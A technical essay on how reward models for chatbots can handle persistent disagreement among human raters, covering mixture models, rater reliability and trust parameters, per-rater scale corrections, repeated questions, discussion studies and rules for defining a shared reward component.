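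A third possible explanation for an even split is that raters want to answer "neither" but pick at random because the interface forces a choice. Repeating questions cannot distinguish this from ordinary inconsistency, but adding a "neither" button can. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a program had to decide whether to average disagreement away, personalise, or ask raters for more information. With anonymous forced choices, it did little better than guessing. It identified all three cases reliably only when it had both repeated questions and a "neither" option.

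Lasting disagreement can come from mistaken beliefs as well as differences in taste. A rater who believes that grief has five fixed stages will probably give the same answer twice, which adds to $\tau$. The formula also assumes that, given the rater's type, the second answer is independent of the first. This assumption fails if the rater remembers the question. Mixture models mostly avoid this problem by linking choices on different pairs, but they depend on the fitted rewards to make that link.

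### Recovering two types from anonymous choices

Anonymous choices can still provide evidence of a mixture when they cover many responses, because a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of such models, as Shirali and colleagues prove. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C by 2 units each, and the other 40% prefer C to B and B to A by 4 units each. A then beats B in 53.6% of comparisons, and B beats C equally often. A single Bradley–Terry model that fits both figures predicts that A beats C 57.1% of the time, but the true figure is 58.9%.

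*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that such departures are usually enough to recover two types. With $n$ items, there are $2n-1$ unknowns: $n-1$ reward differences for each type and the share of raters belonging to one of them. Each pair of items has one probability, which gives one equation, so there are $n(n-1)/2$ equations. Four items give six equations for seven unknowns, which is too few, and five items give ten equations for nine unknowns.

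Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. The researchers rewrote the system as polynomials, used algebra software to check one numerical case with five items, and proved that the result carries over to almost every other case. They then extended it to more items by adding one at a time. For five or more items, the only solutions are the true one and that solution with the two types' labels swapped. There are exceptions, but they have probability zero if rewards and shares are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

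Anonymous choices sometimes cannot show whether two tastes go together. In one population, half the raters like both a religious reply and a long reply more than all the others, and the other half like both less. In a second population, the raters who like the religious reply dislike the long one, and vice versa. If the preferences are equally strong, every pair of replies splits 50–50 in both populations. Linking the choices made by each rater distinguishes the two populations. If raters choose a reply they like over a neutral one with probability 0.9, and a reply they dislike with probability 0.1, the same rater chooses both the religious and the long reply over a neutral one 41% of the time in the first population and 9% in the second.

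Zhang and colleagues regard such cases as pathological and think developers can reasonably ignore them. I would be more cautious with real data, because populations close to an exception produce nearly identical choices, and the theorem assumes exact knowledge of every probability. Even in the 60–40 example, detecting a gap of 1.8 points takes thousands of comparisons of the same two responses, since the standard error with 3,000 is still 0.9 points. A synthetic benchmark can also be an exact exception. If the two users in UF-P-2 judge the same pairs, they split evenly on every pair, and no method can tell them apart using anonymous choices alone.

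The proof also assumes exactly two types, each following the Bradley–Terry model, in the same proportions for every pair. It leaves open whether the result extends to more types, and whether an algorithm could find the solution with a practical amount of data and computation. Chatbot datasets often have only two responses per prompt, so a reward model would have to connect types across prompts through shared features, which the theorem does not cover. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls mixtures of Bradley–Terry models "notoriously difficult to analyze".

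An early experiment with mixtures succeeded on a simple problem but failed on text. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated one rater who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. A single model trained on both raters' comparisons favored lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. A two-part mixture recovered both tastes from 32,768 comparisons that weren't labeled by rater. The same approach failed on sentences, with one simulated rater who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones. Temperature is a single number, whereas a language model has to learn its rewards over an enormous number of possible sentences.

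### Mixtures that depend on the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, also work without rater tags, but let the shares vary with the prompt:

$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_+) - r_k(x,y_-)\big)$$

A small network called a router computes the shares $\pi_k(x)$ from the prompt. The rewards come from $K$ output layers, or heads, on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. A penalty pushes the shares for each prompt towards $1/K$ so that no single head dominates.

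Each comparison has its own sum over types, so two comparisons by one rater need not involve the same type. The components are types of comparison and may not correspond to people. Suppose everyone wants short answers about Python and warm answers about grief. The router could send Python prompts to one head and grief prompts to another, and the model would then have two "types" of rater even though everyone has the same preferences.

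Shen and colleagues motivate the method with a proof that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when groups disagree. But the proof doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry form, so the same bound applies to any model that does not know the rater's group, including their own mixture. For an even mix of the 0.9 and 0.1 types, the best either model can do is predict 50%, which gives an average loss of 0.69. Knowing the rater's type would reduce the loss to 0.33.

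MiCRo therefore has a second stage, in which the router also reads a written context such as a request for clear, easy-to-follow instructions. It trains on 50 labelled comparisons for each kind of context. If head $k$ gave the observed choice probability $p_k$, the router's target weight for that head is proportional to

$$\pi_k\,p_k^{1/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature. With $T=1$ this is step 1 of EM for a single comparison. The researchers set $T$ to 0.001 or less, so if one head gave the choice probability 0.90 and another 0.89, nearly all the weight goes to the former. This is close to hard clustering, which assigns each case entirely to one type. According to Shen and colleagues, MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains a chatbot for the type it serves worst, uses hard clustering.

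The data came from HelpSteer2, which has ratings for five attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, and RPR, which has nine, such as humour and scientific rigour. Each attribute represented a subpopulation of raters who preferred the response rated higher on that attribute. The table gives average accuracy across attributes. Preference-700K is a large collection of comparisons from several sources.

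| Training data | Test data | Single reward | Fixed shares | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

Much of MiCRo's 16-point gain on RPR comes from a weak baseline. The training sets built from HelpSteer2 and RPR left out every pair on which all attributes agreed, and a single reward trained on RPR did far worse on RPR than one trained on either of the other datasets. MiCRo beats the best single reward by about two points. It also used the written contexts and their labelled examples, which the single reward did not, so the table does not show how much the mixture itself contributed.

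The separate heads are more informative about what the mixture learned. On HelpSteer2, the five heads divided mainly into those that favored length and complexity and those that favored general quality. Two heads chose the more verbose response at least 92% of the time and the more complex one 82% of the time, but the more helpful one only 64–66% of the time. The other three were similar to one another and chose the more helpful response 81–83% of the time.

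On RPR, three of the ten heads strongly favoured clarity, rigour and factual accuracy over creativity, while six leaned towards creativity and storytelling. One of the six scored the more factually accurate response higher only 4% of the time. A developer who treated that head as a type of rater with legitimate tastes would be trying to satisfy a preference for less accurate answers. Shen and colleagues warn that heads may learn harmful preferences, and suggest testing each one on safety data and switching off those that fail.

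### Larger pools of annotators

MiCRo's subpopulations were attributes, so its results do not show how well a mixture works with more people. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PrefMoE* with human judgements of simulated robots. They trained a reward model on annotators' choices between short recordings of movement, then trained a robot policy on the reward.

PrefMoE has four reward networks, called experts, and a router that reads the recording. It combines the experts' rewards rather than their choice probabilities:

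$$r(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(y)\,r_k(y)$$

PrefMoE produces one reward for everyone, so it is a pooled reward model with specialised parts. Its experts need not match types of rater. In the earlier faith-reply example, averaging the two groups' rewards by group size gives $-0.4$, which predicts that raters choose the reply 40% of the time. They choose it 53.6% of the time, so to fit that rate, training would have to move the experts or their weights away from the true types.

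The PrefMoE experiments used labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With 10 annotators, robots trained using PrefMoE and those trained using an otherwise identical single-expert model walked almost equally well. With 100, PrefMoE's robots scored 84.3 on average and the single-expert model's scored 77.4. PrefMoE's score hardly changed as the number of annotators grew, while the single-expert model's fell sharply.

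Yuan and colleagues attribute this to experts that learn different criteria, such as stability and forward progress. They may be right, but a larger pool can also include more careless annotators. When the researchers randomly flipped an extra 30% of the labels, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score, while the single-expert model kept 74%. Random flips don't reflect different types of rater, so at least some of PrefMoE's advantage seems to come from general robustness to noise.

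They also argue that multiple experts help only where annotators disagree, citing a maze task on which they say the single-expert model did slightly better. But their results table shows PrefMoE ahead on that task, 65.1 to 60.4. The single-expert model clearly did better on a door-opening task, but without a measure of how much annotators disagreed on each task, this result is only suggestive.

### Choosing the number of types

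A mixture with one type is a pooled model, while one with as many types as raters can give each rater a separate reward. The number of types, $K$, cannot be chosen by training fit, because adding a type never makes the best possible fit worse. A better method is to hold out some comparisons from each rater, infer the rater's type from the rest, and choose the smallest $K$ beyond which predictions of the held-out comparisons stop improving.

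Shen and colleagues found that too few heads reduced accuracy and that extra heads did little harm, since the router gave redundant ones low weight. However, they measured this by picking the best head for each attribute by test accuracy. More heads give more chances to find a good one, so the measure is biased towards a large $K$. With extra heads, the router also needed more labelled examples in the second stage to choose among them. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data.

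In PrefMoE, going from one expert to two raised the average score by 4.2 points, and going from two to four raised it by another 2.7. Without a penalty for uneven use of the experts, the router sent everything to one expert within 1,000 training epochs, so a model with four experts can end up using only one.

Even with a sensible $K$, the types may be unstable, meaning that two training runs group the raters differently. A difference only in the order of the types is harmless. Developers can check for instability by training several times from different starting points and counting how often each pair of raters is assigned to the same type.

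Instability may mean that there are no distinct types. If raters' attitudes to religious language vary smoothly from strong dislike to strong enthusiasm, a two-type model will split the range near the middle and a three-type model will split it in two other places. Two raters with almost identical tastes can then be assigned to different types. A continuous rater vector describes such a population better.

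### Demographic groups as types

Developers could use groups they already know instead of learning types. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest adding characteristics such as age or location to the model's input if these predict which side a rater will take. This requires no comparisons from a new rater, and the groups cannot change between training runs.

Group membership usually predicts individual tastes poorly. Suppose 60% of people in one age group belong to the religious type above and 40% to the secular type. From age group alone, the model predicts that a person will choose the more religious reply $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$ of the time. If the model instead starts with even odds between the two types and the person chooses the more religious reply once, the probability of the religious type rises to 0.9 and the prediction to 82%. In this example, one choice is much more informative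 than the person's age group.

This fits the results of Orlikowski and colleagues, who found that a rater's ID improved predictions much more than demographics did. *PEBS* (2026) describes a direct test that fits a separate correction for each PRISM rater, then uses analysis of variance to compare the variation between demographic groups with the variation within them. If most of the variation is within groups, a separate reward for each group will miss most of what distinguishes raters.

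A mixture model can still use demographics as a starting point by letting the shares $\pi_k$ depend on the rater's group and updating them as comparisons arrive. In the example, one religious choice alone gives a probability of 0.90 for the religious type, and adding the person's age group raises it to 0.93. The group matters most before a rater has made any comparisons, and the rater's own choices soon outweigh it.

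## Telling error and scale use apart from taste

A mixture model explains lasting disagreement by giving each type of rater a different reward. An older family of models assumes that all raters are aiming for the same answer and that some are more accurate than others. When that assumption holds, a developer can use the rater tag to discount unreliable raters and learn a better common reward. But if raters want different things, the model will treat sincere minority tastes as mistakes.

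### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were interested in patient records, where the people recording a patient's condition make mistakes and nobody has the true answer to check them against. They showed that it is still possible to estimate each person's error rate. Their model gives rater $u$ a table of probabilities

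$$e_u[k,c] = P(\text{rater } u \text{ answers } k \mid \text{the true answer is } c)$$

and fits it with the same EM algorithm as a mixture model. Here the unknowns are the true answers instead of the raters' types, so each round estimates the true answers from the current error rates, then re-estimates the error rates from those answers.

Suppose three raters compare two pieces of Python code, A and B, one of which has a bug. The first rater picks A and the other two pick B. We currently estimate that the first rater is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time. These choices then have probability $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$ if A is better and $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$ if B is better. With even prior odds, A is better with probability 0.8, even though two of the three raters picked B.

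The table can also describe lopsided errors. A rater who habitually clicks on the left-hand response will nearly always be right when the better response is on the left and nearly always be wrong when it is on the right.

The estimated accuracies come from agreement between raters, so they are unreliable when most raters make the same mistake. If most raters share the false belief about the five stages of grief, the bereavement counsellor who knows better will get a low estimated accuracy.

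### The reliability parameter

Reward models usually put the same idea inside the Bradley–Terry rule. Each rater gets a reliability parameter $\beta_u$, which multiplies the difference in a common reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,u) = \sigma\big(\beta_u\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

The table shows how often raters with different values of $\beta_u$ would choose the better response.

| $\beta_u$ | Reward difference of 0.5 | Reward difference of 2 |
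|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 98% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 38% | 12% |

In a Dawid–Skene model, a rater is as likely to make a mistake on an easy pair as on a hard one. Here most mistakes happen on close pairs, which is more realistic for a rater who is trying but less realistic for one who misclicks.

The parameter changes the fitted common reward. Suppose a rater with $\beta_u = 2$ prefers A to B, and two raters with $\beta_u = 0.5$ prefer B. A pooled model fitted to these three choices alone would score B 0.69 higher than A. With the reliability parameters, the best fit scores A 0.47 higher than B, because the model assigns the less reliable raters a fairly high probability of error.

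Only the product of $\beta_u$ and the reward affects the predictions, so doubling every $\beta_u$ and halving every reward leaves them unchanged. Developers therefore have to fix the scale, for example by setting the largest $\beta_u$ to 1. Liu and colleagues also point out that a single $\beta_u` per rater is restrictive, because the same person can be reliable on some prompts and not on others. The counsellor, for example, may be the best rater in the pool on grief and a poor one on Python. Some of the methods they survey let $\beta_u$ vary with the type of prompt, or predict it from the rater's background.

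### Opposite tastes look like errors

A rater with $\beta_u = -1$ tends to choose whichever response the common reward scores lower. But

$$\sigma\big(-1\cdot[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big) = \sigma\big([-r(x,y_1)]-[-r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

so the same choices would come from a perfectly reliable rater whose own reward is $-r$. Someone who misread the instructions and keeps picking the worse response is indistinguishable from someone who sincerely wants the opposite of what the others want.

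Values of $\beta_u$ near zero are also ambiguous. If the common reward mostly measures religious language, a rater who clicks at random will have a $\beta_u$ near zero, and so will an attentive rater who doesn't care about religious language. The reliability model is mathematically the same as the low-rank reward model with a single feature, and $\beta_u$ is the rater's weight on that feature, which Barreto and colleagues would call a taste.

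More varied comparisons can help tell error apart from taste. A secular rater who always rejects faith-based replies will still prefer a kind reply to a garbled one, whereas a rater who has mixed up the buttons will choose the garbled one. A model with a single $\beta_u$ for all comparisons cannot represent this difference.

### Inverting a rater's choices

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, deliberately allow trust in a rater to be negative. Their method learns a common reward for simulated robots and a trust parameter for each "expert" who compares the robots' movements. If an expert keeps disagreeing with the reward learned so far, their trust parameter falls below zero, and each of their choices then counts in favour of the movement they rejected.

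The benefit can be large when an expert really is wrong. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, one of four simulated experts preferred worse movements. The new method succeeded about 85% of the time, while a standard method that trusted all four equally hardly ever succeeded. A consistently wrong expert was often more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, the score was 263 with two reliable experts and three random ones. Replacing one random expert with a consistently wrong one raised the score to 533.

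Changing the sign of the reward and of every trust parameter leaves all predictions the same, so the data cannot determine which experts are reversed. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by starting with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in every expert, which makes the first training step roughly a majority vote. They tested this on 200 synthetic datasets for each mix of experts and counted how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

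| Experts | Reward starts at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that this is a majority rule and does not guarantee correctness. When three of four experts are wrong, the method reliably inverts the judgments of the one who is right.

It would do similar damage to a minority with different tastes. Suppose three secular raters each prefer the secular reply by 2 units, and a religious rater prefers the faith reply by 2 units. Pooling gives the secular reply a lead of 0.80. If the model assigns the religious rater a trust of −1, the lead rises to 2.00, as if all four raters had preferred the secular reply by 2 units.

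Now suppose that all four raters prefer a kind reply to a garbled one by 2 units. Pooling gives the kind reply the correct lead of 2.00, but inverting the religious rater's choices reduces it to 0.80. Inversion therefore loses this rater's good judgement where everyone agrees, as well as overriding their taste where the raters differ.

All of the experts in these experiments were simulated, and the reversed ones were reversed on every comparison. With real raters, inverting someone's preferences makes sense mainly after a developer has confirmed a specific fault, such as swapped buttons. Restricting $\beta_u$ to non-negative values is safer, because a rater who disagrees with the common reward can then at worst be ignored.

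### Differences in scale use

In the earlier example of scale use, rater 17 gave the faith and secular replies 95 and 70, and rater 23 gave them 60 and 50. *PEBS* handles this by fitting a straight line for each rater, after an ordinary pooled reward model has been trained:

$$\text{score}_u(x,y) = a_u\,r(x,y) + b_u + \text{noise}$$

The slope $a_u$ measures how widely the rater spreads scores, and the offset $b_u$ measures how generous they are overall. The offset is much like the leniency term for each rater in Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X. One shared reward can explain both raters' scores. If the replies have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, a slope of 31.25 and an offset of 57.5 reproduce rater 17's scores exactly, and a slope of 12.5 and an offset of 45 reproduce rater 23's.

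A line fitted to a handful of noisy ratings is unreliable, so PEBS shrinks each rater's estimates towards the population average. For the offset,

$$b_u^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_u\,b_u + (1-\omega_u)\,b_{\text{average}}, \qquad \omega_u = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_u}$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much true offsets vary between raters and $V_u$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. The slope works the same way. On PRISM, $\tau^2$ for offsets is about 116, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of about 23.5, so $V_u$ is roughly $552/n$ for a rater with $n$ ratings. If a rater's five ratings suggest an offset 20 points above average, $\omega_u$ is 0.51 and the model uses 10 points. After 20 ratings with the same result, it would use 16.

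The researcher tested this on 1,394 PRISM participants by predicting their held-out ratings on the 100-point scale. Error is measured as root mean squared error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and actual rating.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model's own scale | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, shrunk | 23.33 |

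The improvement from 25.52 to 23.33 is 8.6%, and the offsets alone gave 7.5%. Shrunken offsets helped even when the researcher shuffled the reward model's scores, so much of the gain comes from knowing who tends to give high ratings. The method needed about five ratings per rater to beat the common line, and did worse than it with around three. It helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%. Shrinkage pulls raters towards the average, which is a risk for people who really are far from it.

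A rater's individual line doesn't change which response the rater is predicted to prefer, provided its slope $a_u$ is positive. If $r(x,y_1) > r(x,y_2)$, then $a_u r(x,y_1) + b_u > a_u r(x,y_2) + b_u$. Only one of the 1,394 slopes was negative, and only slightly, and pairwise accuracy was 68.34% with or without the individual lines. Positive reliability parameters also give all raters the same ranking, but they can change that ranking because they affect training, whereas PEBS adjusts scores only after the reward model is trained.

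Slopes and offsets can also reflect more than scale use. In a comparison of two scores by the same rater, the offset cancels and the slope multiplies the difference in reward, just as $\beta_u$ does. A shallow slope may mean that the rater uses a narrow part of the scale, or that they care about things the pooled reward model doesn't measure. PEBS attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in what raters value, and much less to rating noise. The offset may also depend on what people chose to ask. When the test held out entire conversations, the improvement fell to 5.9%.

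Demographic groups could not replace the rater tags. The analysis of variance mentioned earlier covered age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After correction for the number of tests, only the link between gender and offset remained, and it explained 1.8% of the variance.

### Asking again

Developers can't tell error from taste from raters' choices alone, so they need other evidence. The table shows roughly what to expect from three raters who all disagree with the majority about a reply.

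| Evidence | Careless rater | Misinformed rater | Rater with different tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | Often changes answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Question with a known answer | Often wrong | Wrong on the topic they misunderstand | Right |
| Stated reason | Vague, or doesn't fit the replies | A claim that someone can check | Something they want |
| Discussion | Corrects the slip | May revise | Usually keeps the answer |

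The simplest of these checks is to repeat a question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looks for accidental repeats in PRISM, where some participants rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

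The researchers examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged that in 25 the rater had no real preference, as with the greeting. In 14 the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like inattention or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These categories depend on the researchers' interpretation of the content. The sample also contains only cases that were already inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general.

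A low $\beta_u$ would treat all of this as noise around a common reward, which may be too simple. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters may be more permissive, as the researchers suggest. Random answering could also explain part of the gap, because someone who answers at random on a 100-point scale will average about 50, which lowers the mean if attentive raters mostly score above that.

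A rater can answer consistently and still misunderstand the question. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can stay consistent with their own earlier answers. Their disagreement is then about what the instructions mean, and the developer should rewrite the instructions before building a reward model for each person.

### Known answers, reasons and expert checks

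Companies that employ raters often include questions with known answers. A rater who reliably rejects broken code and garbled text isn't careless or using the scale backwards, so if that rater also rejects faith-based replies, taste is the more likely explanation. However, these questions only test the topics they cover, and a rater can do well on them while holding a false belief about grief.

This is harder with ordinary chatbot users, who write their own prompts and have no reason to answer test questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing them responses from two models, one known to be better than the other. If an attentive user would choose the better model's response with probability $\mu$, and user $u$ has attentiveness $\eta_u$ between 0 and 1, then user $u$ chooses it with probability

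$$\tfrac12 + \eta_u\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

A user who chooses the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu = 0.6$, or mostly guessing, with $\eta_u = 0.2$ and $\mu = 1$. Choices alone do not distinguish these cases, so Cai and Li assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons labelled by experts. The developer then estimates each user's attentiveness and trains only on the attentive users' choices.

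That estimate of $\mu$ would be rough, since 50 labels give a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If $\mu$ is 0.7, it would also take around 27 comparisons from a fully attentive user before the evidence favoured attention over coin-flipping by nine to one. More fundamentally, using a common $\mu$ ignores differences in taste. A user who prefers the weaker model half the time because they like its shorter answers would look the same as one flipping a coin, and the filter would remove them.

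*Diverging Preferences* inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, but asking raters for their reasons gets closer to the cause. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic online comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. They had initially chosen identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreement to different but reasonable readings of the comment. Only 0% to 9% involved an interpretation that another annotator rejected outright. These annotators shared a coding scheme, so more disagreement would probably remain among people who are simply choosing the chatbot reply they like.

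Annotators' behaviour while rating can also give clues about whether a judgement reflects error or taste. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how people read a prompt and two responses before choosing between them. Re-reading was associated with more agreement between annotators, and long, looping paths through the text with less. The researchers suggest flagging unusually fast reading as possible carelessness and repeated re-reading as possible low confidence. They did not find that reading less of a response led to more disagreement, so skimming may matter less than expected, at least in their data.

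An expert can check the factual part of a rater's reason. If a rater likes a reply because it "explains the five stages", a grief specialist can correct the mistake, but the specialist has no special authority over whether someone should find a prayer consoling. A small set of expert-checked comparisons could also help with the sign problem in inverted ratings, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest outside anchors of this kind.

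### Which disagreements survive discussion

Discussion combines several of these checks, because raters give reasons, hear evidence and can then revise their answers. In the most relevant experiment, *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks. One was to decide whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. The other, which had a written definition, was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place.

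Workers first answered alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three, where one member disagreed with the other two, and had them discuss the case in two rounds of text chat. Afterwards each person privately chose one of the two original answers or a third option, "irresolvable", which let people stop arguing without pretending to agree. A case counted as resolved only if everyone still in the group chose the same original answer.

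The analysis covered 308 groups, whose workers also reported what they thought had caused the disagreement. The odds of resolution were about nine times lower when everyone in a group blamed personal taste than when nobody did. The odds were about four times lower when everyone blamed an unclear definition, and about the same when everyone blamed contradictory evidence in the text. Workers who reached agreement often said that somebody had pointed out a detail they had missed, corrected an assumption or clarified the task.

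This roughly fits the idea of a careful rater, which predicts that discussion removes oversights and misunderstandings and tends to leave differences in taste. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the workers gave these causes after the discussion. A group may have called a case subjective because it had just failed to agree. It is also surprising that disagreements about sarcasm, the more subjective task, were no less likely to be resolved than those about the written definition.

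Some workers may have agreed out of deference. Groups were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another, which could mean that this person had the best argument or that the others gave up. The researchers also offered a bonus when everyone chose the correct answer, which gave workers a reason to converge.

In *DeliChess* (2026), twelve trainee annotators labelled messages from group discussions of chess puzzles, then revised their labels after seeing a reference set. Their agreement with the reference rose from 65% to 92%. The researchers warn that the second figure should be read as a measure of how people respond to the reference, not as independent agreement. To find out whether discussion changed people's minds, a developer could ask them to judge similar new pairs alone a week later.

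Discussion takes time, so it is best reserved for cases where it might help. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separates ambiguous cases from those on which people disagree. Ambiguous cases get more context, and disputed ones go to a discussion that also produces new guidelines. For the grieving user, the added context might be whether the user is religious. Raters 17 and 42 might then agree on which reply suits this user, even though they would want different replies for themselves.

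### When the rater changes

All these methods assume that a rater stays the same from one comparison to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk doubt that this holds for people who label under sustained strain. They predict that such raters will increasingly favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation.

Suppose rater 42 chooses the faith reply 20% of the time when rested and 60% of the time after hours of distressing work, and does half of the labelling in each state. A rater-conditioned model that gives rater 42 one fixed tag would learn a rate of 40%, which is wrong for both states. A reliability model would probably lower $\beta_u$, even though rater 42's choices follow a clear pattern that depends on working conditions.

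A shift that many raters share also changes the pooled score. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from strained raters, whose probability of choosing a given response is higher by $\delta$, the pooled probability rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the pooled reward difference goes from zero to 0.12, however many raters take part.

That is small, but reinforcement learning can magnify it. In theory, the fully optimised policy multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds more than triple.

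These numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has yet shown that such strain changes how people compare chatbot responses. The PEBS results give a little evidence of stability. When the researcher fitted each rater's line on earlier ratings and used it to predict later ones, the improvement was 7.6%, close to the 8.6% from a random split. But PRISM participants held only about five conversations each, so they are a poor guide to people who do this work full time.

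A company with its own raters could test the hypothesis fairly cheaply. It could repeat a few comparisons at the start and end of shifts, record what each rater read in between, and see whether the answers moved in a consistent direction.

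## What counts as the shared component

Repeated questions, expert checks and discussion can show that some disagreements are mistakes. A split reward has to divide the remaining disagreement between its shared and rater-specific components. Raters' choices do not determine how much belongs in the shared component, so the developer has to add a rule that does.

### Many splits with the same predictions

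Write rater $u$'s reward as a shared component $s$ plus a rater-specific component $d_u$. For any function $c$ of the prompt and response,

$$r_u(x,y) = s(x,y) + d_u(x,y) = \big[s(x,y) + c(x,y)\big] + \big[d_u(x,y) - c(x,y)\big]$$

Moving $c$ from every $d_u$ into $s$ leaves each rater's reward unchanged, so every predicted choice also stays the same. Suppose rater 17 prefers the faith reply by 2 units and rater 42 prefers the secular one by 2. The shared component could score the replies equally, with rater-specific differences of $+2$ and $-2$. It could also favour the faith reply by 2, with rater-specific differences of 0 and $-4$, which treats rater 17's taste as the norm. More comparisons would not determine $c$, because it can take any value even when the developer knows both raters' rewards exactly.

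The ambiguity is harmless as long as the developer only uses $r_u$. It matters when the developer uses $s$ alone, for example to score responses for a new rater or to train one chatbot for everyone.

One way to fix the split is to make $s$ an average of the raters' rewards. A data-weighted average weights each rater by their number of comparisons $n_u$, and an equal-weight average counts every rater once. A third rule, meant to capture agreement across opposed groups, sorts raters into camps, averages within each camp, and weights the camps equally.

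Developers who never choose a rule still get one from their training settings. They usually penalise large rater-specific components to prevent overfitting. In a simplified model with squared error and a penalty of $\lambda d_u^2$ for each rater, the best $s$ is a weighted average in which rater $u$ has weight

$$\frac{n_u\lambda}{n_u+\lambda}$$

With a very strong penalty, each rater's weight is proportional to $n_u$, the number of comparisons they made. With a very weak one, all raters have equal weight. If one rater made 200 comparisons and another made 20, a penalty of $\lambda = 20$ gives them weights of 18.2 and 10. The choice of penalty therefore also affects how much influence the most prolific raters have.

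### Three raters and flattery

Suppose three raters all value accuracy at $+1$. Two of them value flattery at $+1$ and the third values it at $-1$. The third rater made 200 comparisons and the others made 20 each.

| Rule | Accuracy | Flattery, one rater dislikes it | Flattery, all like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-weighted average | 1 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Equal-weight average | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Balanced camps | 1 | 0 | 1 |

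Small weights can matter a lot once a chatbot trains on the score. With the equal-weight average, a false reply with four units of flattery scores 1.33, higher than a plain, accurate reply, which scores 1. With balanced camps, the false reply scores 0.

Balancing cancels whatever the camps dispute, including facts, so its result is not always closer to what careful raters would endorse. If two raters like a reply that describes the five stages of grief and a third, a bereavement counsellor, dislikes it, balancing gives the five stages a weight of 0. The score then no longer rewards the majority's mistake, but it does not penalize it either, even though the counsellor is right. Balancing also lets one person cancel the preference of 999 others if that person counts as a camp.

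When all three raters like flattery, every rule keeps it, because any average of 1, 1 and 1 is 1. Careful raters might well reject flattery on reflection, but the developer can't learn this from rater tags when nobody in the data disagrees. They would need evidence from outside the comparisons, such as expert checks.

### When raters write their own prompts

These averages are based on the assumption that all three raters judged the same kinds of reply. In PRISM and in ordinary chatbot use, people write their own prompts, so raters with different tastes also judge different kinds of reply.

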